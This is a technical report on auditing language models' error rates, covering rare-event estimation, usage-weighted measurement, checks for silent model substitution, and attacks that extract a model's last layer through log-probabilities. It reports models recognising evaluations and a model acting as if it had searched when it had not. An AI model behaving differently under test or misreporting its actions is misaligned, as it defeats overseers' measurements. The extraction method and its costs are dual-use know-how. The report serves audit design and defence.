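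Activation extrapolation estimates the probability of a failure without searching for one. The auditor runs the model on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to its activations or logits, and reads the probability of failure from the tail. Suppose the target's logit is on average 10 below the highest logit, and this gap has a standard deviation of 2. The target becomes the top choice only if the gap closes, which is five standard deviations from the average. Under a normal distribution, the probability of that is about 3 in 10 million.

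Wu and Hilton's stronger version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many produce the target.

Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by QLD. The bell-curve method barely beat a constant guess, which represented plain sampling. Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling fails if the search never finds a failing input. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random.

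In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Some methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, for which the scoring formula is undefined. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimate for a target using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of the other targets. An auditor couldn't make this adjustment, because it requires the true probabilities that the auditor is trying to estimate.

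Parulekar and Liu's score stays finite when the estimate is zero, and it has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They also propose an estimator, GA-AMLS, which starts by drawing activations from a distribution fitted to ordinary ones. At each stage, it keeps the activations closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them for the next stage. If one in ten activations passes each of seven stages, and those that pass the last produce the target, the estimate is one in 10 million.

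They tested it on the same three models and eight kinds of input. The importance sampling estimates often fell to zero for the rarest targets. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, GA-AMLS did best on the one- and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized heavily, QLD did better than GA-AMLS because it tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. An auditor might prefer an estimate that tends to be too high, but it would lead them to reject some true claims.

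The estimates were also imprecise. Across methods and settings, the spread of errors between targets ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or from a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Even the "true" values are rough for the rarest events, since 4.3 billion samples contain only about four cases of a one-in-a-billion event. GA-AMLS and QLD can also count activations that no real text would produce. Parulekar and Liu describe GA-AMLS as "not a formal safety-certification method", and nobody has shown that it works on larger models.

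### Rare answers to a fixed question

Other researchers keep the question fixed and estimate how often the model's randomly sampled answer fails. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) comes closest to measuring factual errors. In it, Angell, Singhal and colleagues added a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that pushes the activations towards some behaviour, to a copy of each model. On harmful requests, reweighting answers from these copies gave estimates that matched those from plain sampling, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

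Angell and colleagues also measured how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B hallucinated on 20 leading questions, using another language model as the judge. They chose leading questions because a typical question has a negligible chance of producing a hallucination, so they could not have checked the importance sampling estimates against plain sampling. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. It helped less with hallucination than with sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because hallucinations were more common on these questions.

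In another test, harmless rewordings of a request changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Auditors can therefore infer little about a product's overall rate of harmful answers from an estimate for one wording.

Yang and colleagues measured much rarer events by retraining the copy's weights. They used GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma-2, and most of their events were the appearance of a chosen token somewhere in the text. For tokens with a probability between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computing used for training. On GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. Yang and colleagues chose simple events because they could calculate the true probabilities accurately,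 which would take a prohibitive amount of computing for very rare events defined by an AI judge's verdict.

Liu and colleagues compare access levels within a single method called Weighted Ensemble. The model writes many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the method makes extra copies of partial answers that look likely to fail, drops some of the others, and adjusts the answers' statistical weights to keep the estimate unbiased. All the text comes from the original model, so the method needs no log-probabilities. The auditor can decide what to copy by scoring the partial text or by grouping the answers according to their activations.

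On one prompt, a tiny story-writing model produced about one toxic story in 80,000. Choosing by text score alone needed about 2.6 times as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. The two best versions that used activations early in the story and text scores later needed about half as many as plain sampling.

The paper also gives relative errors of 49.7% for the text score and 1% to 4% for the versions that use activations, but these figures exaggerate the difference. They are errors in the average of 40 runs, and single-run estimates had a standard deviation larger than the probability being estimated. On Llama-3.1-8B, where each average came from only five runs, the errors for three kinds of harmful request were 32% to 61% with text scores and 14% to 26% with activations.

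An auditor can also search for rare answers with text alone. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. They repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result according to a score. This method could estimate densities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could with about as many generated tokens.

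The method works best with a score that changes gradually as the text approaches a failure, as with reading difficulty but not with a single wrong digit in a drug dose. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found no cases of any event rarer than about one in 100,000.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. For each test query, they estimate the probability that the model's answer shows a given behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then fit a power law to the ten riskiest queries. Under this law, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

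Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halved when the number of queries grew tenfold. If that pattern continues, the forecast is 10⁻² for 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹ for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of failure on any single query among 90,000. For misuse, meaning requests for dangerous information, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes, deployment sizes and Claude models in their main misuse experiment, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. This method assumes that the test queries and the later ones come from the same population.

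The method doesn't require log-probabilities, though most of the experiments used them. With log-probabilities, one run of the model gives the probability of a fixed sentence or keyword. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues used only repeated sampling. They collected 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries, or 500 answers to each when too few queries had produced a failure, and counted the answers that contained a keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest probability would exceed 50% were correct 75% of the time.

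This method took at least a million answers, and it works only if several test queries already fail occasionally. An auditor with 100 answers per query can't distinguish a failure probability of one in 10,000 from one in a billion. An auditor with access to log-probabilities can, but only for a failure they can write down in advance.

### Applying these methods to factual errors

An auditor could write out one dangerous factual error in answer to a question, such as a tenfold overdose, and use log-probabilities to find how likely the model is to write exactly that. The result is a lower limit on the error rate for that question, since the model could usually word the same error in other ways or make a different one. It could therefore disprove a developer's claim that the error rate is below a certain level, but it could not confirm that claim.

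Wu and Hilton suggest using another model to define failure, for example by counting a piece of code as a failure if GPT-4 classifies it as buggy. This definition is precise enough for importance sampling, but the auditor then measures how often the judge model flags an answer, not how often the answer is wrong. As with any imperfect grader, false alarms matter most when errors are rare. If one answer in a million is wrong and the judge flags one correct answer in 10,000, the estimate will be about 100 times the true error rate.

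Importance sampling is a partial remedy because it can give experts a few hundred suspected failures to check instead of a million mostly correct answers. If they discard the false alarms, the weights of the remaining failures give a corrected estimate. That estimate would still leave out any errors that the judge missed and any that the altered copy seldom makes.

A copy of the model steered towards hallucination may well under-represent factual errors, because steering could make it invent more details without making it repeat the misconceptions it learned in training. If the original model repeats such a misconception every time it is asked the relevant question, the failure is rare only because few people ask. One answer is then enough to reveal the error, but the auditor has to find the question first.

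Gradient search is hard to use for measuring rare wrong answers, because changing the question can also change the correct answer. If the search replaces one drug's name with another, the auditor needs a new reference dose. Wu and Hilton didn't have this problem because their target token stayed the same for every input. They also knew the exact probability of every input, whereas a hospital has no formula for the probability of a patient record.

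The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues is of little use for ordinary factual errors. Most models get some factual questions wrong every time, so the riskiest question in the test already has an error probability close to 1 and there is nothing left to forecast. The method could still be useful for severe errors if the auditor can grade many answers to each question and none of the test questions produces such errors often.

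None of these experiments measured how often a model makes rare factual errors on realistic questions. For the hospital, weight-level access might reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often the software makes a severe error on a given record. That access alone would not establish a rate of one in 100,000 across all records.

Knowledge of the subject can help more, and the auditor needs only text and records to use it. Suppose 1% of notes mention blood thinners, and the auditor has good reason to think all severe errors occur in those notes. If 3,000 randomly chosen notes that mention blood thinners contain no severe errors, the severe error rate among all such notes is below 0.1%, which puts the overall rate below one in 100,000. This method needs a hundredth as many notes as plain sampling, but it relies on the other 99% containing no severe errors. Checking that assumption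 to the same standard would take about 300,000 more notes.

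## What must auditors see beyond the model to know its error rate in use?

An auditor can measure an error rate precisely and still be wrong about the product's error rate in use, because the rate depends on the questions as well as the model. Suppose a chatbot gets 4% of general-knowledge questions wrong, 10% of health questions, and 30% of questions about local rules such as parking permits and voting deadlines. The auditor's test contains these topics in different proportions from the questions users ask.

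| Topic | Error rate | Share of the test | Share of users' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 4% | 50% | 20% |
| Health | 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Local rules | 30% | 15% | 40% |
| **Overall error rate** | | **10.0%** | **16.8%** |

With 1,000 questions, the auditor would report 10% plus or minus 1.9 points, which excludes the 16.8% that users experience. A bigger test with the same mix of questions would only narrow the interval around the wrong number. An auditor who knows nothing about the users' mix can conclude only that the overall rate is between 4% and 30%.

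Reading the weights wouldn't help, because they contain no record of what people ask. Usage records do. If the developer shares just the last column of the table, the auditor can reweight the results:

$$\hat\theta = \sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k, \qquad SE = \sqrt{\sum_k \frac{w_k^2\,\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{n_k}}$$

In this formula, w is a topic's share of users' questions, p̂ is the error rate measured on that topic, and n is the number of test questions about it. The estimated error rate is 16.8%, plus or minus 3.2 points. The margin is wide because only 150 test questions about local rules carry 40% of the weight. An auditor who knew the mix of users' questions in advance could have matched the test to it and reduced the margin to 2.2 points.

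Weighting test results by each topic's share of real use can't correct for differences between test questions and users' questions on the same topic. Test writers tend to ask clear questions with one right answer, while a user may misspell a drug's name or build a false assumption into the question. To account for these differences, somebody has to test the model on a random sample of real questions.

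Published error rates for chatbots' answers about elections vary widely. Gardner's test, described earlier, put the rate at 13.9%. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in a test by Forum AI, nearly 36% of answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Differences in the questions may explain only part of this gap, because the two tests also covered different chatbots and dates. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) is based on 2,400 answers about ten states, which the researchers chose partly for recent rule changes and controversies. Choosing states this way is a sensible way to find errors, but it doesn't give the rate that an average voter would see.

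### What developers measure on real conversations

Developers have the usage records, and OpenAI has used them to measure factual errors. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 release, gives these results for real ChatGPT conversations with web search on:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
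|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column shows whether a model avoids errors by saying little. The first two columns have similar values for gpt-5-thinking but measure different things. If 4.5% of claims are wrong and an answer has 7.2 correct ones, there is roughly one wrong claim in every three answers, yet fewer than one answer in 20 has a major error. The headline figure depends heavily on what the grader counts as major, as it does with "severe" in the Pieces claim. Outsiders can't apply a different threshold because the conversations are private.

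OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), safety reports published with the new models, use a different measure. OpenAI took conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, then measured how often the new model made any error in its reply and how often it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that the absolute rates should be much higher than in production, so a customer can't use them to estimate how often ChatGPT is wrong. The selection also favours the new model over the earlier one, because the set contains only conversations in which the earlier model was flagged for an error, and even that model would get some of them right by chance if asked again.

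OpenAI has also developed a method that preserves the mix of conversations users have. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model then wrote the next reply, and another model graded it. They could then compare the predicted rates with the rates after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, most of which have little to do with factual accuracy. The closest are "fabricated facts" and "concealed uncertainty".

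The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, which is useful for deciding whether a problem is common or rare but far too rough to certify an error rate. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI predicted a 10% fall in concealed uncertainty compared with GPT-5.5. It said the rate of fabricated facts was very low and its grader for them was less precise, so many flagged cases may be false alarms. OpenAI also couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed its measurement pipeline.

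The sample in Williams and colleagues' ChatGPT experiments leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who don't allow OpenAI to train on their data, and all requests through the developer interface. It would therefore not include hospital software that calls a model through that interface. An auditor of such software should ask for usage records from the hospital or the software company, who can see the questions sent to the model.

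### Can outsiders check these rates?

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that anyone can download. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and the users agreed to publication in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers had recent OpenAI models write new final replies for about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with private production data.

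Williams and colleagues report that for three GPT-5-series models, rates predicted from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates predicted from recent production data. An error of 2.44 times would turn a true rate of 10% into about 4% or 24%. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories than for the rest. Sheahan and Carroll associate those six with agentic use, in which a model works with tools over many steps. They include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, the categories closest to hallucination. For concealed uncertainty, predictions became about three times worse when the grader couldn't see the model's hidden reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see.

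Only OpenAI could find out how far off the WildChat predictions were. An outsider who applied the method to another company's model would not know how far off the resulting rate was unless that company ran the same comparison.

### Sharing usage data without exposing users

The auditor may need only a list of topics and the share of questions in each, not the conversations themselves. Such a list reveals little about any user, and the shares can be approximate. In the opening example, rounding each share to the nearest whole percentage point would change the overall error rate by at most about 0.1 points. The developer has to sort the conversations honestly, and the auditor should choose the topics, because a developer could otherwise merge a topic with a high error rate into a larger one with a low error rate.

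A more complete option is for the auditor to write the grading procedure and the developer to run it on real conversations, returning only counts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly suggests having an AI system analyse or summarise information for the auditor when it is too sensitive to share.

That arrangement also relies on the developer to run the right code on the right data. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) discusses two tools that could reduce this reliance. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data without showing the data to the people who wrote the code. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. The paper discusses these tools for access to models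 and training data, but usage records pose the same problem. According to the paper, both tools probably need to become more efficient, and enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. Neither tool would show that the developer had put in a complete set of conversations. To check that, an auditor could compare the number of records with billing or server logs.

### The product around the model

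People use a model through a product, which may add a system prompt (standing instructions from the company), a search tool, filters and a limit on how long the model reasons. Such additions were at issue in a dispute over Gardner's election test. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) reported that about one in three answers from Claude were wrong or outdated, compared with one in four from Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, through which software sends the questions. The testers said they got comparable results on the web interface.

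That answers the objection only if the sample of web answers was large enough. With 200 answers from each interface and an error rate of one in three, the difference between the two error rates has a 95% margin of error of 9 percentage points. The results could therefore look comparable even if there were a real improvement from 33% to 25%.

VOA reported that Meta criticised a 2024 test, which found 51% of chatbots' election answers inaccurate, for using the developer interface. The objection is reasonable in principle. In an October update to *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT users in the United States now get voting information compiled with state and local election officials. It describes this as a feature of ChatGPT, so a test through the developer interface might miss it. The type of product also matters. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots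 would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots handled false narratives better than the AI summaries in search engines did.

Search tools affect error rates even on simple factual tests. When OpenAI tested its ChatGPT agent on short factual questions and questions about people, it compared the agent with o3 using web browsing. With browsing, o3 had a lower error rate than it had on the same questions in its own system card, where it could not browse.

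The error rate in use also depends on the reasoning effort users choose. On the user-flagged conversations, GPT-6 Astra's advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was especially large at very low reasoning settings. An auditor who tested both models only at the highest setting would understate the newer model's advantage for people who use low settings. OpenAI reports many results as a curve across effort levels, but an auditor needs to know how often people use each setting to calculate a single rate from that curve.

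A system prompt can reduce failures much more in one model than in another. OpenAI tested models on office tasks and counted harmful outcomes such as unauthorised purchases, rather than factual errors. Adding its standard instructions about when to ask the user for confirmation cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, but GPT-6 Astra's only from 3.4% to 3.0%. If instructions about uncertainty or sources affect factual errors as unevenly, an auditor who tests without the system prompt can't apply the same correction to every model.

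Even developers have trouble reproducing their own products in tests. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The actual figure was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one. With a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by the change in users' conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. OpenAI also corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publishing them because of a misconfiguration.

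An auditor should therefore test the product itself where possible, through the interface that its users have. If the volume of questions makes the developer interface necessary, the auditor needs the system prompt, the list of active tools and filters, and the usual reasoning setting. All of these are outside-the-box information. (A later section covers whether auditors can legally demand it.)

### Is it still the same model?

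An audit's findings apply to the model that answered the auditor's questions. The provider may later update that model, compress it to save computing power or send some requests to a cheaper one. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings and that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, which requires continuous monitoring.

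Monitoring a product by repeating the audit takes a lot of grading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 12%, an auditor needs about 3,800 graded answers before the change and as many after it. Checking whether the model's answers have changed at all takes less work, because nobody has to grade them.

The simplest way to check whether a provider has substituted another model is to ask the same question many times. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to a borderline question 60% of the time and the substitute does so 40% of the time. If the provider sends every request to the substitute, about 97 answers each from the audited model and the live service give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. But if the provider sends only 10% of requests to the substitute, the service's share of "yes" answers falls from 60% to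 just 58%, and the auditor needs about 9,500 answers from each.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) addresses this kind of partial substitution. The auditor needs a full copy of the approved model but only text from the provider. In a rank-based test, the auditor might use the copy to generate 99 answers to a question, score them with the provider's single answer, and record the rank of the provider's answer. If the models are the same, every rank from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Ranks that bunch together over many questions indicate a different model.

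*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) needs far fewer requests than the yes-or-no check. It detected 10% substitution with a few hundred requests, which cost cents, plus a few minutes of computing to score the answers on a local copy of the model. It focuses on answers that the approved model would be unlikely to write. For example, if a fifth of the substitute's answers contain wording that the approved model would almost never produce, 10% substitution puts such wording in 2% of all answers. The chance that 300 requests include none is then only 0.2%.

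Even honest providers serve the same model in different ways, such as on different hardware, so a sensitive test could wrongly flag them all. Mei and colleagues kept false alarms within their limit on all 26 ordinary honest services they checked.

Both methods require a local copy of the model, so they suit open-weight models that other companies host. For a closed model, access to the weights would let the auditor generate and score as many reference answers as necessary, but a developer can provide much of this benefit without giving that access. Charnock and colleagues recommend stable access, which lets the auditor keep querying the same version after the developer releases a newer one. The auditor could then compare new answers from that version with answers from the public product. Without stable access, the auditor can save several hundred answers during the audit and compare later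 answers with those.

Log-probabilities make such comparisons cheaper. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a test that needs only one token of output per request. The auditor sends the same prompt repeatedly on two occasions, or to two services, and averages the log-probability of each candidate token. (Repeats are necessary because the values vary slightly even when nothing has changed.) The test statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

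$$S = \frac{1}{n_{\text{tok}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{tok}}}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

The auditor then shuffles the responses between the two groups many times, recalculating S each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a gap as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the two services differ. This test is more sensitive than comparing text because, as in next-token scoring, random sampling adds no noise. An auditor who sees only text would need about 2,000 answers to distinguish a probability of 0.70 from one of 0.66, but log-probabilities show that difference almost directly.

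This is probably the strongest case for log-probability access in an audit of error rates, but OpenAI's limits on log-probabilities, described earlier, make that access less useful. A check with reasoning off could show that the underlying model had changed but would miss a change in how long the product lets the model reason.

All these tests detect differences, not errors. A harmless software update could set one off, and a deterioration in the search tool might not affect a one-token reply. An alarm is a reason to measure the error rate again, but the rate may change without one, because users' questions also change. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more within a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain some of this.

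### Different behaviour under test

A provider that recognises an auditor's account could give it longer reasoning or more searches than ordinary customers get. The auditor can make this harder by buying access through ordinary accounts and mixing test questions with everyday ones. The auditor can also send the same questions through an official audit account and an ordinary one, then use the tests above to compare the answers.

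The model may also recognise when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own conversations and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They separately checked how often its hidden reasoning referred to how someone would grade or monitor it.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|
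| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0.84% |
| Tests that tempt the model to cheat | 100% | 76.03% |

GPT-5.2 could identify question-and-answer tests almost every time, mostly from obvious features such as exam-style wording, but it seldom reasoned about grading while answering them. This suggests the problem is smaller for factual tests than for tests of cheating. Williams and colleagues didn't compare error rates on the same facts inside and outside a test, so this is only indirect evidence about accuracy.

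Recognising a test can't give a model knowledge it lacks, but it could make the model check its work more carefully, which would make the measured error rate too low. On the other hand, if training has rewarded guessing on exams, as Kalai and colleagues argue, the model might guess on a test question where it would tell a user that it didn't know, and the measured rate would be too high.

An auditor can test this with text alone by asking for the same 1,000 facts twice, once as exam questions and once as ordinary requests. If the two versions give different results for 10% of the facts, the 95% margin of error on the difference in error rates is about 2 percentage points. The auditor should use several wordings of each kind, because rewording a question can change the answer for other reasons. Real users' questions largely avoid the problem, since GPT-5.2 classified simulated deployments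 as evaluations about as rarely as it did real conversations.

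## What can be extracted from a model through its outputs and log-probabilities?

Log-probabilities reveal more about a model than its text does, which makes them useful to both auditors and competitors. A competitor can use them for model extraction, which means recovering a model's parameters, or facts about its design, from its responses. In 2024 two groups of researchers showed that this works on commercial models, though only for the last layer. A competitor can also copy a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs (distillation), which requires only text.

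### Why lists of scores give away the last layer

The last layer of a language model turns a short list of activations, the hidden vector, into one logit for every token in the vocabulary. In Meta's first LLaMA models, the hidden vector has 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. Each logit is a weighted sum of the hidden numbers, so the whole layer is one matrix multiplication:

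$$\ell = W h$$

Here h is the hidden vector and W holds the layer's weights. Take a toy model with two hidden numbers, four tokens and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Three prompts might give these logits:

| | Hidden vector | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prompt | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Second prompt | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
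| Third prompt | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Suppose an outsider sees the logits but not the hidden vectors. The third row of logits is the sum of the first two. Every other prompt will also produce a weighted sum of those two rows, because the model has only two hidden numbers to vary. By collecting more rows and seeing that this pattern holds, the outsider can learn that the hidden dimension (the length of the hidden vector) is 2.

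The same two rows reveal the layer itself, up to a linear change of coordinates. Written as columns, they form a matrix that equals W times an unknown one:

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\\4&3\\5&0\end{pmatrix} = W\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The outsider has the matrix on the left but doesn't know how to split it into the two on the right. The outsider's version of the model has the hidden vector (1, 0) for the first prompt instead of (3, 1), but it produces the same logits.

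Commercial interfaces return log-probabilities rather than logits, but this hides very little. Converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit in a row. For the first prompt that number is 5.42, so 3, 1, 4 and 5 become −2.42, −4.42, −1.42 and −0.42. The differences between the tokens' values don't change, and subtracting each row's average removes the effect of the shift.

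Computer arithmetic has limited precision, so no row is an exact mix of others. Researchers instead measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction and look for the point where the variation drops almost to zero. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested this method on six open models whose dimensions they knew. Their estimate was right or off by one for five of them. For GPT-2 Small they got 757 instead of 768, and showed that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

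### What the 2024 attacks recovered

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tried the attack on five of its commercial models. OpenAI confirmed that the dimension recovered for each model was exactly right.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| Babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
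| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Recovering the last layers of Ada and Babbage cost under $20. The paper's summary gives a cost of under $2,000 for GPT-3.5-turbo, which matches the "instruct" version but not the chat version in the last row. Carlini and colleagues didn't extract the last layers of the three newer models because they wanted to keep those weights secure. They also deleted the data they had collected.

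In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently reached a similar result for under $1,000. They collected nearly 6,000 sets of next-token probabilities from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the variation dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th directions. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and corrupted data can only push the estimate up. Most known models with that dimension have about 7 billion parameters, but a guess that gpt-3.5-turbo is the same size is even less certain, since some designs store many more parameters than they use for any one token.

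The attack did not recover any layer before the last. A non-linear step, which a matrix multiplication can't represent, separates each layer from the next, so the argument about mixes of rows doesn't hold there. Carlini and colleagues say in their blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that the attack probably can't be extended to a whole model. The last layer is also a small part of a large model. In LLaMA-65B, it has 262 million weights (8,192 × 32,000), about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer, though they thought it might help other attacks.

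More recent work has not changed this picture much. *From Models to Services* (2026), a November survey of security research on hosted models, still relies on the 2024 attacks for the exact recovery of parameters. It also describes LLMmap, which works from text alone and uses eight well-chosen questions to identify which of 42 model versions is running behind an application, with over 95% accuracy. Withholding log-probabilities therefore does little to help a company hide whose model it uses.

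### Is the leak useful to auditors?

Finlayson and colleagues regard the leak as a feature that providers may want to keep. A model's possible score lists form a kind of signature, because another model's lists almost never fit the same pattern. In their tests, an output from one saved version of Pythia-70M, a small open model, fitted that version's pattern but not the patterns of versions saved just before or after it.

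An auditor could use the signature to find out what a provider has changed, while the one-token test described earlier can only show that something has changed. If the scores change but still fit the old signature, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If they no longer fit, the provider has probably retrained the whole model or substituted another.

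To build the signature, though, an auditor needs scores for the whole vocabulary on thousands of prompts, and those scores reveal the model's last layer. The one-token test is the better choice for auditing error rates, because the auditor has to measure the rate again after either kind of change and knowing which one occurred saves little work.

### What each defence costs a measurement

An interface that returns log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens hides most of each row. The attacks on OpenAI's models worked because its interface also offered logit bias, a setting that raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens. Customers use it, for example, to ban a word or restrict answers to the letters A to D. Combining logit bias with log-probabilities exposed scores that the short list would have left out. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, and its models were not vulnerable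 to these attacks.

Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' use of logit bias and log-probabilities together, which makes the attack much more expensive but still possible.

The table lists what the main defences do and what an auditor loses. Some entries in the last column are calculations explained below.

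| Defence | Effect on extraction | Cost to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Remove logit bias | Blocks every method known in 2024 | Can't read tokens outside the list |
| Forbid logit bias with log-probabilities | Makes it about ten times as expensive | The same |
| Return fewer log-probabilities | Makes it slower | Looser limits on missing tokens |
| Round the values | Blurs the drop in variation | Can hide small chances of error |
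| Add random noise | Prevents it if the noise is large enough | More requests to detect a change |
| Limit the number of requests | Makes it slower or stops it | Little, except in tests for rare failures |
| Redesign the last layer | Can prevent it | None, if the log-probabilities remain accurate |

Removing logit bias barely affects an error rate, because an answer missing from the list of most likely tokens must be unlikely. Cutting that list from 20 tokens to five raises the maximum probability of a missing answer from 5% to 17%. This matters little on a multiple-choice test, where the most likely tokens are mostly the answer letters. It would hurt detection more, since Moslonka and colleagues' entropy score kept improving as the list grew to about 8 to 10 tokens. Perplexity needs only the log-probability of the token that the model wrote.

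Rounding log-probabilities can bias an estimated error rate. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 97% on every question, which is a log-probability of about −0.03. If the interface rounds to one decimal place, the auditor sees 0, which means 100%, and reports an error rate of zero instead of 3%. With two decimal places, the estimate is off by at most half a percentage point. An auditor can also avoid the problem by adding up the probabilities of the wrong answers, because rounding changes a small probability by only a small amount. For example, a wrong answer with a probability of 3% has a log-probability of about −3.51, and rounding that to −3.5 still gives about 3%.

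Noise mostly affects tests of whether the model has changed. In the earlier comparison of two services, an auditor with text alone needed about 2,000 answers from each. If each reported log-probability carried fresh noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the auditor would need about 45 requests to each, which is more than without noise but far fewer than with text alone. Carlini and colleagues warn that noise could make a model less useful to ordinary customers.

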